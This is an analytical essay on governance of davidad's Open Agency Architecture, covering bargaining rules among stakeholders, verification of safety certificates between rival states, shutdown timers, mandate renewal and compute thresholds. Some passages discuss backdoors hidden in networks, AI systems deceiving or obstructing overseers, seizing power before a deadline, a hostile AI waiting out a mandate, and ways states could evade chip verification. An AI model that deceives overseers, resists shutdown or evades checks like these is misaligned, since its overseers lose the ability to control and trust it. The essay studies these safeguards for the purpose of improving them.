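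The options include lotteries between policies. Nash assumed that each party would value a lottery at the average value of its possible results, weighted by probability. Lotteries can make agreement possible where no single policy would. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) give an example with three stakeholders and three options, where every option falls below at least one stakeholder's minimum standard. A lottery that selects the options with probabilities of 25, 60 and 15 per cent meets all three stakeholders' standards on average.

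A party that loses a lottery will want to know that nobody rigged it. For the public random numbers, davidad suggests drand, a network of organisations that jointly publishes numbers none of them can predict or control. The parties would also have to agree in advance which published number counts, or the organiser could choose one that gave the result it wanted.

### Two parties and three policies

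Suppose A and B can choose among three policies. The first is worth 10 to A and nothing to B, or (10, 0) for short. The second is (0, 10), and the third is a compromise worth (7, 7).

If the random dictator is equally likely to be A or B, each party gets 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, so the disagreement point is (5, 5). The compromise gives each party a gain of 2, so the product of the gains is 4. No mixture of policies gives a higher product, so the rule picks (7, 7).

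Now suppose the lottery picks A 80 per cent of the time. The disagreement point moves to (8, 2), and the solver can't choose the compromise outright because A would get only 7. It can still choose a lottery between the compromise and (10, 0). If t is the chance of the compromise, A gets 10 − 3t on average and B gets 7t, so the product of their gains is

(2 − 3t) × (7t − 2)

This is largest when t is 10/21, or about 48 per cent, which gives A about 8.57 and B about 3.33. B's figure is an average, since B has a 52 per cent chance of getting nothing.

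The weights largely determined this result before any bargaining took place. They set the disagreement point at (8, 2), so no agreement could have given A more than 9.14 or B more than 4.67. The rule picks the compromise outright only if A's chance of being dictator is between 42 and 58 per cent. Above that range, A gains about 0.07 and B loses about 0.17 with each additional percentage point.

A different bargaining formula would change less. If the solver gave both parties equal gains over (8, 2), the result would be (8.8, 2.8). davidad may not have been attached to Nash's formula. In a message to social choice researchers titled *ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI*, Heitzig (2024) reported that davidad wanted to work with their community. But any formula of this kind needs a disagreement point, and choosing one reopens the dispute over how to weight stakeholders.

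Another problem is that if the talks failed, the parties would presumably go back to racing rather than pick a dictator at random. Suppose A expects to get 8 from the race and B expects to get 1. With equal chances, A would get only 7 under the rule, so it would walk out. Critch lists this among the problems a negotiation framework has to solve, because a policy can be Pareto-optimal and still give a party less than its best alternative to an agreement.

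A would stay if its chance in the lottery were at least 72 per cent, and at 72 per cent A would get 8 and B 4.67. If the parties instead used the race itself as the disagreement point, A would get 8.79 and B 2.83. The random dictator gives B more here, but only because the coalition has found weights that A will barely accept. If the most powerful members can insist on such weights, the lottery mainly reflects their power and is only formally fair.

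### The objection about fanatics

In April 2024, Thomas Cederborg objected in a comment under davidad's post that this disagreement point could give a few hostile people enormous power. He had made the argument in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for an AI that does what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. In the version Cederborg criticises, delegates for every person negotiate as though a lottery would settle the vote.

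Suppose one person in a group of 100 is a fanatic who believes that the other 99 are heretics and deserve to suffer. A powerful AI could make each heretic better off by 1 or worse off by 1,000. If a dictator were chosen at random, any heretic chosen would pick the gain for all 99, and the fanatic would pick the punishment. Each heretic therefore has a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, an average loss of about 9.

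The solver has to choose an outcome that the fanatic considers at least as good as a 1 per cent chance of the worst punishment. An outcome in which nobody suffers doesn't qualify. The heretics would gain from any certain punishment milder than a loss of 9, so under the rule a loss of 5 for each of them could be a fair bargain.

This seems to be a sound objection to the rule as davidad first stated it. It requires only that the AI can harm people much more than it can help them, and that at least one stakeholder sincerely wants that harm. The lottery protects this fanatic, but dropping it isn't an easy fix because it also protects ordinary minorities. Cederborg notes that without it, even a narrow majority could do anything it liked to everybody else.

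### davidad's reply

davidad answered that the random dictator doesn't get to dictate everything. It chooses only among Pareto improvements, measured against a world with no superintelligence. Hurting heretics would leave them worse off than in that world, so no dictator could choose it.

The economist Andrés Salamanca has studied a similar idea, which he calls conditional random dictatorship. In his version, each party has the same chance of becoming dictator, and the dictator can choose only an outcome that the others would still take part in. The bargaining solution he builds on this includes the Shapley value as a special case, so the idea has a respectable basis in game theory.

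The reply answers Cederborg's original objection, because it removes the threat of the worst punishment. It also makes the weights matter less. Suppose A and B would each have 3 in a world without superintelligence, and A still has an 80 per cent chance of being dictator. Whichever of them became dictator would now have to leave the other with 3 on average. The disagreement point moves from (8, 2) to (7.57, 4.14), and the rule gives A 7.90 and B 4.90, which is almost 50 per cent more than it gave B before.

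davidad doesn't say whether the minimum applies to the average or to what actually happens. The difference is large. A lottery between (10, 0) and the compromise can give B 3 on average and still leave B with nothing most of the time. If every policy that might come out of the draw had to leave both parties with at least 3, only (7, 7) would remain, and the weights wouldn't matter at all. The stricter reading protects people far better, though in most cases it would also leave the solver with fewer options.

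The new baseline is also hypothetical. Nobody can observe the world without superintelligence, so the parties would have to agree on a forecast of it, and a party could ask for more by predicting that it would have done very well in that world. The baseline is generous to a country that expects to lose the race badly, but a country that expects to win might reject it, because it thinks its alternative to a deal is winning the race.

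### When no improvement is left

Cederborg agreed that the clarified rule would prevent the punishment but replied that it might also prevent everything else. He imagines two people, Gregg and Jeff, who both think an AI has a duty to punish heretics but disagree about who the heretics are. Everyone is a heretic according to at least one of them. Each thinks an AI that spares heretics is worse than no AI, and no compensation would change his mind.

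Every outcome that improves somebody's life is unacceptable to either Gregg or Jeff, so no Pareto improvement exists and the random dictator has nothing to choose from. Cederborg points out that two such people in a population of billions are enough to cause this.

The logic is correct, and one person may be enough. Someone who believes that nobody should ever build superintelligence, on any terms, would prefer the baseline to every policy the solver could offer. This view is much less exotic than Gregg's, and people can hold it without wishing anyone harm.

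Rivalry between states could have the same effect. If two governments each cared only about being ahead of the other, any policy that pleased one would displease the other. Real governments also care about prosperity and survival, so a large enough gain could probably win them over. But rivalry seems a more serious problem for the coalition than Gregg and Jeff, because the rival governments are sure to take part in the bargaining.

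The coalition could avoid Gregg and Jeff by bargaining only among a few dozen stakeholders, but that would bring back the danger to everyone else. Cederborg considers a bargain between Bob, who wants heretics punished and thinks half of all people are heretics, and Dave, an altruist who wants people's lives to go as well as possible on average. Suppose everyone's life would be worth 2 without superintelligence. A policy that lowered the heretics to −4 and raised everyone else to 10 would bring the average to 3. Bob and Dave would both prefer it, and it would count as a Pareto improvement because no heretic takes part in the bargain.

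In the OAA, at least, people would discover the problem before deployment. Choo and colleagues study how to use only yes-or-no answers to find a lottery that meets every stakeholder's minimum standard, or prove that none exists. They argue that such a proof is useful because designers then know to add new options rather than keep searching. For example, if one stakeholder insists on at least a 60 per cent chance of the first of two options and another insists on the same for the second, no lottery between the two can meet both demands, but a third option might satisfy both stakeholders.

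This is good advice when stakeholders object to particular risks, but it wouldn't help with Gregg and Jeff, because no redesign could satisfy both. The obvious fallback is to satisfy as many stakeholders as possible, but Choo and colleagues show that finding the lottery that does this is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. The number of questions also has to grow in proportion to the number of stakeholders, so running the procedure directly on a whole population would require a great deal of automation.

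davidad's own wording gives him some room. He asked for a process "as close as possible" to a fair Pareto improvement, which he could still look for when an exact one doesn't exist. He would then need a way to measure closeness, and to decide whose objections to override.

One way to decide is to give each group a limited veto. Dong and colleagues cite a proof by the economist Hervé Moulin that, if some option is always to survive, the most a group can have the power to veto is a share of the options equal to its share of the voters. In a world of 8 billion people, Gregg and Jeff could then veto one option in every 4 billion, which solves the problem they pose. But two people whom a policy would actually kill would have the same tiny veto, and davidad's baseline was supposed to protect them.

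### Ignoring hostile preferences

Cederborg's 2023 post proposes a remedy that changes which preferences count. The AI would take account of a preference about Steve, an ordinary person with no special influence, only if the preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The same rule would apply to preferences about everyone else.

This would help a good deal. Gregg's and Jeff's wishes about heretics would no longer count, so improving somebody's life could again be a Pareto improvement. Bob could not use his wish for punishment to bargain with Dave. The rule also treats everybody alike, and nobody has to draw up a list of forbidden beliefs.

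It wouldn't remove every veto. The person who opposes superintelligence on principle has a preference about machines that doesn't refer to Steve or anyone else. That preference would still count, so the solver would still have no improvement to choose.

The rule also excludes some preferences that most people would want to keep. Wanting a murderer to stay in prison is a preference about the murderer, who probably doesn't approve. A government that wants a neighbouring country to give up nuclear weapons has a preference about that country's people, many of whom might object. Other cases are open to abuse. Gregg could sincerely say that punishment is good for a heretic's soul, and so claim to care about the heretic's well-being. Cederborg concedes that many borderline cases would be classified arbitrarily. He offers the rule as a necessary condition, useful mainly for rejecting bad designs,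 and doesn't think it is sufficient to make an AI safe.

Someone would have to decide these cases before the bargaining began, because the decision determines what the parties can bargain about. In the OAA, the coalition's members, who also write the specifications, would presumably decide. A government could then classify its dissidents' demands as hostile to officials, or a rival's security concerns as hostile to its own citizens. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* treats any such boundary as a change to the set of views a system can represent, so the boundary needs as much justification as the bargaining formula.

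A narrower exclusion might work better. The coalition could define the baseline in terms of each person's own life, including their safety, health and resources. Gregg could veto a policy that made him poorer but not one that made his neighbour comfortable. His other preferences could still count when the solver chose among the policies that passed. The members would have to agree on what makes a life go well, but they need some agreement about that anyway to write specifications against harm. However, the principled opponent of superintelligence would also lose his veto, and he could fairly complain that the coalition had gone ahead without his consent.

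### The advantage of exaggerating

No certificate can establish how much a stakeholder values a policy. In the example with equal chances, suppose B is honest and A claims the compromise is worth only 4 to it instead of 7. The solver then mixes in a 23 per cent chance of A's favourite policy to compensate A. A's true average rises from 7 to 7.68, and B's falls to 5.42.

B can do the same. If both claim that the compromise is worth only 4, it appears worse than the random dictator lottery, which is worth 5 to each, so the solver rejects it and the parties get the lottery. The table gives their true average results, with A's first.

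| | B is honest | B claims 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | 7, 7 | 5.42, 7.68 |
| A claims 4 | 7.68, 5.42 | 5, 5 |

Game theorists call this pattern Chicken. Each party wants to be the only one that exaggerates, and both lose if neither backs down. The danger is greatest when the parties know roughly what each other wants, as governments often do, because they can then work out how far they can exaggerate before the bargain fails. Such exaggeration also undermines davidad's second reason for wanting a fair rule, which was to let stakeholders cooperate without hiding their goals.

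Critch warns that a party may exaggerate how well it would do without a deal, so that the other party offers it more. Davidad's disagreement point removes this incentive because the fallback is a lottery over policies, so claims about outside options don't affect the calculation. However, his clarification partly restores the incentive, because the parties can exaggerate how well they would do in a world without superintelligence.

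*Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (Myerson, 1984) extends Nash's bargaining solution to parties with private information. One of its three axioms concerns random dictatorship. Myerson's solutions are incentive-compatible, meaning that neither party gains by lying. They are fair and efficient on adjusted, "virtual" scales of value, which account for the need to keep the parties honest. Some gains may therefore go unused when measured by the parties' real values. That loss could well be acceptable, but Myerson's result covers two parties choosing from a known set of outcomes. The OAA would have many more stakeholders, and language models would have helped each of them work out its values.

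### Parties with different beliefs

davidad wants the system to accept differing models of the world as well as differing aims. This changes what a good bargain looks like. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show why with an example about a cake.

Alice and Bob own a robot that will either divide a cake equally between them or give it all to one of them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. They both prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

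Critch and Russell prove that every Pareto-optimal policy starts with some weight on each party and evaluates each party's interests using that party's own beliefs. After each observation, the policy multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to it. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice then has 90 per cent of the total weight. The relative weights stay fixed if the parties have the same beliefs.

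Small differences in forecasting skill compound. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and every year A assigns a probability of 60 per cent to what happens, while B assigns it 40 per cent. After ten years the ratio of their weights is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, and A has 98 per cent of the total. davidad's top-level policy might run for several decades, so a member only slightly worse at forecasting could lose nearly all its influence within the first decade.

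Critch and Russell see this partly as an opportunity, because disagreement about the facts gives the parties something to trade. They worry that two nations that can't agree on a policy for a shared AI system will race to build separate ones. A shared system that offers each nation 27 instead of 20, by its own estimate, is easier to agree to.

But Alice and Bob together expect 54 from the bet, yet it always produces 30, while splitting the cake always produces 40. If red and green are equally likely, each of them gets 15 on average from the bet, less than they would get from half a cake. The bet is a Pareto improvement judged by their own beliefs, but it reduces total well-being compared with splitting the cake. davidad asked for a process that is good by both standards, and in this case the two standards conflict.

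The arrangement also gives more weight to the aims of good forecasters, which is wrong, or at least surprising, although it makes sense for a system to trust them more about the facts. Countries with large intelligence services and many scientists would tend to gain influence at the expense of countries without them. The losers would have agreed to this in advance, but they might not stand by the agreement afterwards. Critch and Russell mention that parties need to remain willing to uphold a contract once its bets have been settled.

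Their theorem makes the strong assumptions that the parties know each other's beliefs and continue to disagree, and that they don't control the system after creating it. Critch notes that one party often has information that another lacks. The other party may want to trade for it, perhaps by giving up some of its weight. For governments, this would mean trading intelligence for influence during the negotiations.

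The OAA's treatment of uncertainty might reduce the betting. Critch and Russell give each party exact probabilities, whereas the OAA judges a plan by the model in which it does worst. If Alice thought the chance of red was between 50 and 90 per cent, and judged the bet by its worst case, she would value it at 15 and prefer half the cake. A party that reasoned this way would refuse many bets that an ordinary forecaster would take. The certificates would also limit the damage from betting, because the system could follow only policies that met the agreed specifications, however far the weights moved.

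### Different attitudes to risk

Parties that agree about the probabilities may still disagree about which risks are worth taking, and Nash's rule tends to favour the bolder party. Suppose A and B must divide 100 units of computing power, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A values every unit equally. B is more cautious and values a quantity by its square root, so it would rather have 30 units for certain than an even chance of all 100. The rule gives A about 67 units and B about 33. In a simple division like this one, a party gets a larger share if it is believed to be less cautious, though economists have found that the cautious party can sometimes do better when the outcomes are themselves risky.

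*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that the choice of decision-makers could matter even more. The paper warns that if an AI system pursues humanity's interests based on a few people's preferences, humanity might appear "much less risk averse than the average or median human", or even eager for risk. It also argues that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than the risk of extinction humanity should accept, because the species can recover from the loss of an individual. If this is right, the coalition can't find an acceptable risk of extinction just by asking people what risks they take in their own lives.

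The random dictator has a similar weakness. Suppose nine of ten stakeholders would choose a policy with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the tenth would choose one with a 10 per cent risk and larger profits. If each is equally likely to be picked as dictator, the average risk is 1.9 per cent, nearly double what nine of the ten would have chosen. Bargaining starts from that level of risk unless the baseline rules out the riskier policy.

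The procedure in Choo and colleagues has the opposite tendency. Each stakeholder sets its own minimum standard, and a deployment goes ahead only if it meets all of them, so the most cautious stakeholder effectively sets the limit. Erring on the side of caution is probably better for a decision that could kill everyone. But one very cautious member could also block the plan while less cautious countries outside the coalition kept building.

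Even a strict limit can fail if it applies only to averages. Choo and colleagues give the example of a service that sends 90 per cent of its traffic to a powerful but risky model and 10 per cent to a safer one. With millions of requests, the results will be close to the average. But the OAA would deploy only one top-level policy, so there would be only one draw. A government that tolerated a 2 per cent risk might accept an even lottery between a policy with a 4 per cent risk and one with none, because the average is 2 per cent, but it would face twice its limit if the riskier policy were drawn.

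If the draw took place before the stakeholders' vote on deployment, the government or any other party that lost could try to block the result, despite having just agreed to the risk. The coalition would do better to vote on the lottery as a whole and draw the number last.

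## How members check each other and how long the mandate lasts

Once the members agree on a policy, most of them have to rely on something a rival built. Certificates would let them do that without trusting the rival, but only for what the certificate covers. davidad's time limit would regularly give the members a chance to change course and let a large member demand better terms.

### What a member can check for itself

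Suppose an American laboratory trains the policy and the Chinese government wants to know whether it is safe. Chinese engineers would need the policy, the world-model, the specification and the certificate, and would run the proof checker on their own computers. If the checker accepted the certificate, the policy would meet the specification in that world-model, whatever the laboratory's motives. The engineers would not have to take the checker on trust, because *A list of core AI safety problems* requires a formal proof that the checker works correctly, and a suspicious government could also write its own.

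Testing would reassure members much less than a proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a developer can hide a backdoor that is extremely hard to detect without knowing its trigger. A proof deals with this better because, as davidad notes, the checker works with the entire network, including the parts nobody can interpret. If a backdoor could cause forbidden behaviour anywhere in the world-model, no valid proof would exist.

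The members therefore have to agree on the world-model, the specification and the checker, but not on whether the builder is honest. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions as verification scales up. This should suit rivals, because they can argue about a written assumption more easily than about each other's intentions.

Dalrymple also allowed for certificates that give weaker assurance. These would record a randomised calculation that estimates the risk more accurately the longer it runs. The checker would confirm that the random numbers came from a public source. Otherwise, a builder whose unsafe policy passed one run in a hundred could repeat the calculation until it passed and submit only that run. Even with this check, the other members would have only an estimate of the risk, and would need to agree on how long the calculation must run.

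### What a certificate leaves open

The host could verify one policy and deploy another. A stretch goal in Dalrymple's thesis was software that turns a verified network into a program that computes exactly the same function. That would prevent translation errors, but a host that controls the machines could still run a different program.

Special hardware might help members check each other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which ARIA commissioned, discusses AI chips with an extra processor that makes verifiable claims about what the chip has done. Two blocs that distrusted each other could each supply one such processor, and the device would lock down if the processors' outputs differed. Other countries could rely on the device as long as the two blocs didn't collude.

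Nobody has built a verification system to the standard the coalition would need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers cases where a government gets chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users to collude against the party doing the checking. Most of the technical problems specific to such cases had received little or no work by early 2025.

Checking also creates a secrecy problem. The Chinese engineers ordinarily need a copy of the policy to run the checker, and the laboratory may not want to give a rival a system that can act at planetary scale. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that verification through extensive openness could compromise national security and speed up technology transfer between competing states.

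Ammann's 2026 thesis treats these as problems of making proofs portable and private. A regulator might want to accept a company's safety case, or one team might want to build on another's verified component. Whoever relies on the proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system they are dealing with. If the details are sensitive, a zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a valid certificate exists without revealing the policy. Ammann thinks these methods need further work before they suit systems of this size. Her examples are also easier than the coalition's situation, since a regulator can usually inspect a company and punish it for lying.

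The world-model may be wrong, too. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues want it to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where possible. But a member may prefer to leave something out. A government that knew of a secret flaw in a rival's power grid would have to reveal it to make the model accurate, and would then lose the chance to use it in an attack.

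Dalrymple wanted software to compare incoming data with the model while the policy runs. A backup policy with stronger safety guarantees would take over if the main policy failed its checks. All members would need to see the warnings, because the host might be tempted to ignore one that interrupted something profitable.

A certificate also can't show that a member has no second system, and the shared tools could help a member build one. In the comments on his list, davidad accepts that someone could replace the model's deliberately vague treatment of human behaviour with a detailed account of how people's nervous systems respond to language. The resulting policy would probably try to persuade people, and it could still have a valid certificate.

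Members would therefore have to inspect each other's hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how to locate AI computing power, confirm that known hardware isn't running a large training job, and confirm that the results of model evaluations are authentic. For chips with built-in guarantees, Aarne and Petrie suggest extensively testing a random sample of perhaps one in a thousand. If a member slipped 1,000 doctored chips into production, the testers would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one. But stealing a powerful model may take only one doctored chip, which the testers would have a 0.1 per cent chance of examining.

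A member could also claim that some chips were lost in transit and then install them in a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie propose making chips that stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed. The authorities could then refuse to renew the licences of missing chips.

### Open tools and secret models

The first ARIA thesis kept the machine-learning work secret but let anybody use the software for writing world-models and specifications and for checking certificates. Developers could patent their work on this software only if they pledged not to use the patents aggressively. Dalrymple wanted the software to support "a global assurance mechanism" for internationally agreed norms, and thought a patchwork of proprietary rights would hinder that.

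The secrecy, which was meant to prevent misuse, was to cover most concrete ideas for algorithms as well as the trained models.

Both decisions are reasonable, but together they mean that most members can check a policy but can't make one. Suppose the host offers two certified policies, one that gives it 70 per cent of the benefits and one that gives it 60. The other members can confirm that both are safe, but they can't find out whether an equally safe policy could have divided the benefits more fairly. If the host left the coalition, they would still have the tools but no policies to check.

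The planned exchanges with counterparts abroad would have dealt mainly with making their systems compatible and jointly safe, and the secret organisation would have decided what to share. A stronger check would be to place members' own staff inside the organisation, much as Aarne and Petrie propose stationing a representative of each major bloc in the factories that make trusted chips. Each extra person with access makes a leak more likely, so this would probably work only for a few large members.

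The imbalance remains even though ARIA cancelled the secret work. Private companies, mostly in the United States and China, now have the models that could train such a policy, so most members would still depend on a host.

### From one week to several decades

In his 2022 post, davidad suggested that the founding coalition might limit the top-level policy to "some number of decades". A longer term gives alignment researchers more time but prolongs any harm from the founders' mistakes. Kolly and Segerie give much shorter limits as examples, about a week for the high-level policy and a minute for the narrow agents. The two accounts are compatible if the coalition grants a mandate for decades and human operators restart the policy every week, though neither describes this arrangement.

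The limit would work through a shutdown timer. During training, developers would give the policy a large penalty if it is still running after the deadline. If it can earn at most one point an hour, it can earn no more than 168 in a week, so a penalty of 1,000 would outweigh anything it could earn in that time. davidad prefers this to an off switch, which a system with a goal may have reason to stop people from pressing. The timer doesn't depend on anybody's decision, so the system gains nothing by deceiving or obstructing people. A trained network might still fail to learn to stop on time, and davidad relies on formal verification to rule that out.

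The timer also makes seizing power less useful to a policy, because the effort has to pay off before the deadline. This strongly restricts a narrow agent that runs for a minute but only weakly restricts a policy that has twenty years.

A policy that controls a power grid has to hand over the controls before it shuts down. davidad hopes it will care "quite a lot about gracefully shutting itself down on time". Somebody also has to be ready to take over, and after twenty years the members may have few people who remember how to run the grid.

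Kolly and Segerie also describe a way to end the policy early, called "revert", in which operators delete the high-level policy and repeat the modelling, training and checking. It is meant for malfunctions rather than for a policy with the wrong aims. Reverting would not undo whatever the policy had already built, and it would leave the world without the policy's protection while the members prepared a new one. Kolly and Segerie don't say who could order it. If any member could, each could threaten to do so. If it took a majority, a country that the policy was harming would need other members' agreement to stop it.

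With a one-week limit, the specification doesn't have to cover as much. davidad is optimistic about finding rules that would keep people safe for a few weeks, just as someone who knows nothing about music can protect their hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. Kolly and Segerie warn that relying on such partial rules for decades could be risky.

But short terms require the members to agree more often. If they voted every week, they would have to agree 520 times in ten years. Even if each vote had a 99.9 per cent chance of success, they would have only about a 59 per cent chance of avoiding a lapse. A twenty-year term requires only one vote, but later governments would have to honour what their predecessors signed, and the United States would hold five presidential elections in that time.

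Enemies would also know when the protection ends under any fixed term. A reader of davidad's list pointed out that a hostile AI could wait until then, and suggested that the system might block powerful AI unless people had approved it with a cryptographic key. davidad confirmed that he had a limited period in mind. If the coalition used such keys, it would need to decide who would hold them after the mandate ended.

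### When a large member wants to leave

Suppose the five actors from the earlier example have all joined, with weights of 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8 per cent, and have approved a ten-year mandate. In the tenth year A, which has the largest weight, elects a government that campaigned against the mandate. davidad gives no rule for renewal. If renewal takes two-thirds of the weight, A can block it alone, because the others have only 65 per cent. If it takes a simple majority, like the first vote to deploy, the others can renew without A, but the system would then be operating in a country whose government rejects it.

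If the vote fails, the timer stops the policy but leaves its factories, sensors and data centres in place, and davidad doesn't say who would own them. In practice, A's government would control whatever was on its territory. A would also have the open tools and a copy of the world-model, so if it had capable models of its own, it could train a policy to serve A alone and get a valid certificate for that policy. The other members could do the same, and the race would resume with better equipment than before.

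If A only wants a larger share, threatening to leave could be enough. In the invented figures below, cooperation is worth 100 in total, and the two sides split equally what they gain by cooperating instead of separating.

| | A alone | Others without A | A's share if it stays | Others' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the founding | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| After ten years, with much of the equipment in A | 40 | 35 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
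| After ten years, with equipment that no side can run alone | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

A's share rises by almost a third, although nobody's aims have changed. The threat is believable because A would get 40 by leaving, as much as it gets under the original deal. davidad's bargaining rule gives such threats no weight, but it can't make A stay. The other members could foresee this at the founding and refuse to let the system build so much in A, even if A were the best place for it.

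One possible remedy, based on the last row of the table, is to spread the equipment so that no side can use it alone. Aarne and Petrie mention the same idea for chip production, and note that no state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. The drawback is that even a small member might then be able to stop everything.

Aarne and Petrie also propose a renewal procedure for rules built into chips. Every approving state has to sign a change, and each set of rules expires after, say, three months. If the states can't agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones, so no single state can shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign. In the OAA, the other four members could use a similar procedure to keep the old policy running while they negotiated with A.

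States could exploit such a procedure if it were badly designed. With only three approving states, two could threaten to let the rules lapse unless the third gave way. If very few signatures were enough, a small group could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie consider restrictive basic rules that would apply whenever the current ones expired. In the OAA, a similar fallback might keep water and electricity running and stop everything else. A failed vote would then be less dangerous, so threatening one would give states less leverage.

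Rules built into chips slow down a state that wants to leave the agreement, because it has to make new chips without them. Yet Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on mutual checking would probably be more stable. If one state breaks it and the others notice, they can respond immediately. With built-in rules, a state that had secretly found a way around them could get ahead while everyone else's chips were still restricted.

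A state's decision to stay in the coalition depends partly on how likely it thinks the race is to end in catastrophe. By one estimate, a perceived risk of 10 per cent could be enough to keep it in if it values winning the race 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power and would have a 75 per cent chance of winning by breaking away first. In Dalrymple's model, the corresponding figure for the ten-year route was about 34 per cent, because the other player stays committed even while its rival races. That figure would fall to about 15 per cent if the other player started racing as soon as it saw the breach, and this cut the first player's chance of winning to 75 per cent. Members who could detect a breach within days might therefore stay together even if they thought catastrophe much less likely.

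## What the plan asks of non-members

The OAA requires three things of states and companies outside the coalition. They must keep their training runs below limits that others set, and let inspectors check. They must accept a pivotal process whose aims were negotiated internationally, perhaps without them. Once the system is running, they must also accept whatever it builds. In return they would get protection from catastrophe and, in principle, a place in the negotiations.

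davidad wrote detailed rules for the first demand. He wrote much less about the other two, and almost nothing about what would happen to a state that refused.

### davidad's rules for training

davidad published *Compute Thresholds* in July 2023, a month before the problem list in which he made global thresholds his answer to unsafe superintelligence built by somebody else. The rules have a narrower purpose, which is to prevent a "lab leak", an accident while a model is still in training.

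The plan sets two limits on the number of computing operations used to train a model. Above the Frontier threshold, inspectors must oversee the training as it happens. Above the higher Horizon threshold, nobody may train a model without special permission. davidad gives no figure for either threshold.

The inspectors would work for a state or an international body. They should know frontier AI well but have no past or present conflict of interest with the organisation they inspect. A fixed share of each run's computing budget would go to oversight, including tests for dangerous capabilities at several points. Inspectors could pause a run whenever the model seemed to be getting too dangerous for the precautions in place, and the developer could appeal.

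Before starting a run above the Horizon threshold, a developer would have to convince a supermajority of a neutral international board of experts that its safety measures were adequate. Every party to the compute rules would then have to agree. This unanimity requirement could give outsiders more power than anything else davidad wrote. If the OAA's own AI systems needed a run that large, a country that had signed the compute rules but stayed out of the coalition could veto it.

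Both thresholds would rise slightly every day, on a published schedule, because a pause that ended all at once could produce a sudden jump in capabilities. They would fall only if someone discovered a way to train models with less computing power, and only after a fast, formal vote by the expert board.

The count includes all operations used to develop a model since September 2021. Suppose a university downloads a model that took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and adapts it with another 10²¹. The adapted model counts as slightly more than 4 × 10²⁴ operations, although the university performed only about one four-thousandth of them. Without this rule, a developer could split a large training run into several small ones that would be counted separately.

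The rule also counts the computing behind any models that helped write the training data. A developer can avoid this by starting from random weights and using only data that provably existed before September 2021. The rule looks almost unworkable for anyone training on today's web, since nobody can tell which models wrote which pages. A strict reading would add the computing behind several large models to the total for nearly every new model, including small ones built in countries with no frontier developer.

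davidad also weights operations by their numerical precision, since a model learns less from a cruder calculation. In his example, a 4-bit multiplication counts as 0.7 of a standard operation and a 16-bit one as 1.2. He would base the real weights on experiments that varied only the number format.

He leaves licensing, registering training plans, tracking chips and verifying the size of training runs for later work. These are a large part of what is asked of outsiders, because they determine who may enter a country's data centres and what they may look at there.

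### Living with the system

The second and third demands are less clear. Stakeholders choose the pivotal process, according to Kolly and Segerie, so a country that isn't a stakeholder has no say in it. davidad doesn't describe the planetary-scale infrastructure, but in the comments on his 2022 post he calls the system "anti-AGI defensive", so it would presumably detect and stop dangerous AI. That may require equipment on or above other countries' territory.

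In the footnote that mentions this infrastructure, davidad would score the policy only on the effects of its own actions for a fixed period after deployment, while the system builds the infrastructure. If terrorists released a virus in that period and the system did nothing, the deaths would not count against it. Outsiders would therefore have a guarantee against harm from the system from the first day, but no guarantee against harm from anyone else until the infrastructure was finished.

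Some features of the design should reassure non-members. *A list of core AI safety problems* proposes penalising a plan for moving the world away from the course it would take without powerful AI. It also proposes capping the plan's score at a reasonable probability of success, such as 98 per cent, so that the system gains nothing by seizing more power to make success slightly more certain. The world-model is deliberately vague about people's decisions, which is meant to make leaving people alone the best way to avoid the penalty.

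But a system meant to end the acute risk period cannot leave alone an outsider who is about to train a dangerous model. The specification would need an exception for such cases, and the coalition's members would write it. The exception might cover only training runs above the Horizon threshold, or it could extend to chip factories, research groups or a government that shelters them.

The benefits to outsiders in return would be similarly uneven. A country that took part in the bargaining could insist on doing at least as well as it would without superintelligence, while any other would depend on whatever minimum the members had set.

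The protection was also uncertain. In a comment on the 2023 list, davidad put the chance that the OAA would work in time at about 30 per cent. The compute limits might still be worth accepting, because they would reduce the danger even if the rest of the plan failed. A government would be right to judge them mostly by how much they would reduce the danger on their own.

### What could happen to a state that refused

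davidad asks for "effectively-global" thresholds and doesn't say how to deal with a state that ignores them. A more complete answer comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead.

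The draft is a different plan from the OAA. It would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, whereas davidad wants to use very capable AI inside a secure container to end the danger. The coalition could hardly adopt the draft unchanged, because its limits would probably prevent the coalition from training the AI that searches for proofs.

| | davidad's rules, 2023 | MIRI draft, 2025 |
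|---|---|---|
| Training needs oversight above | Frontier threshold, no figure | 10²² operations |
| Training is forbidden above | Horizon threshold, no figure | 10²⁴ operations |
| Changes to the limits | Up a little every day, down by expert vote | By agreement among the governing states |
| Research on better algorithms | No ban | Ban on work that advances towards superintelligence |
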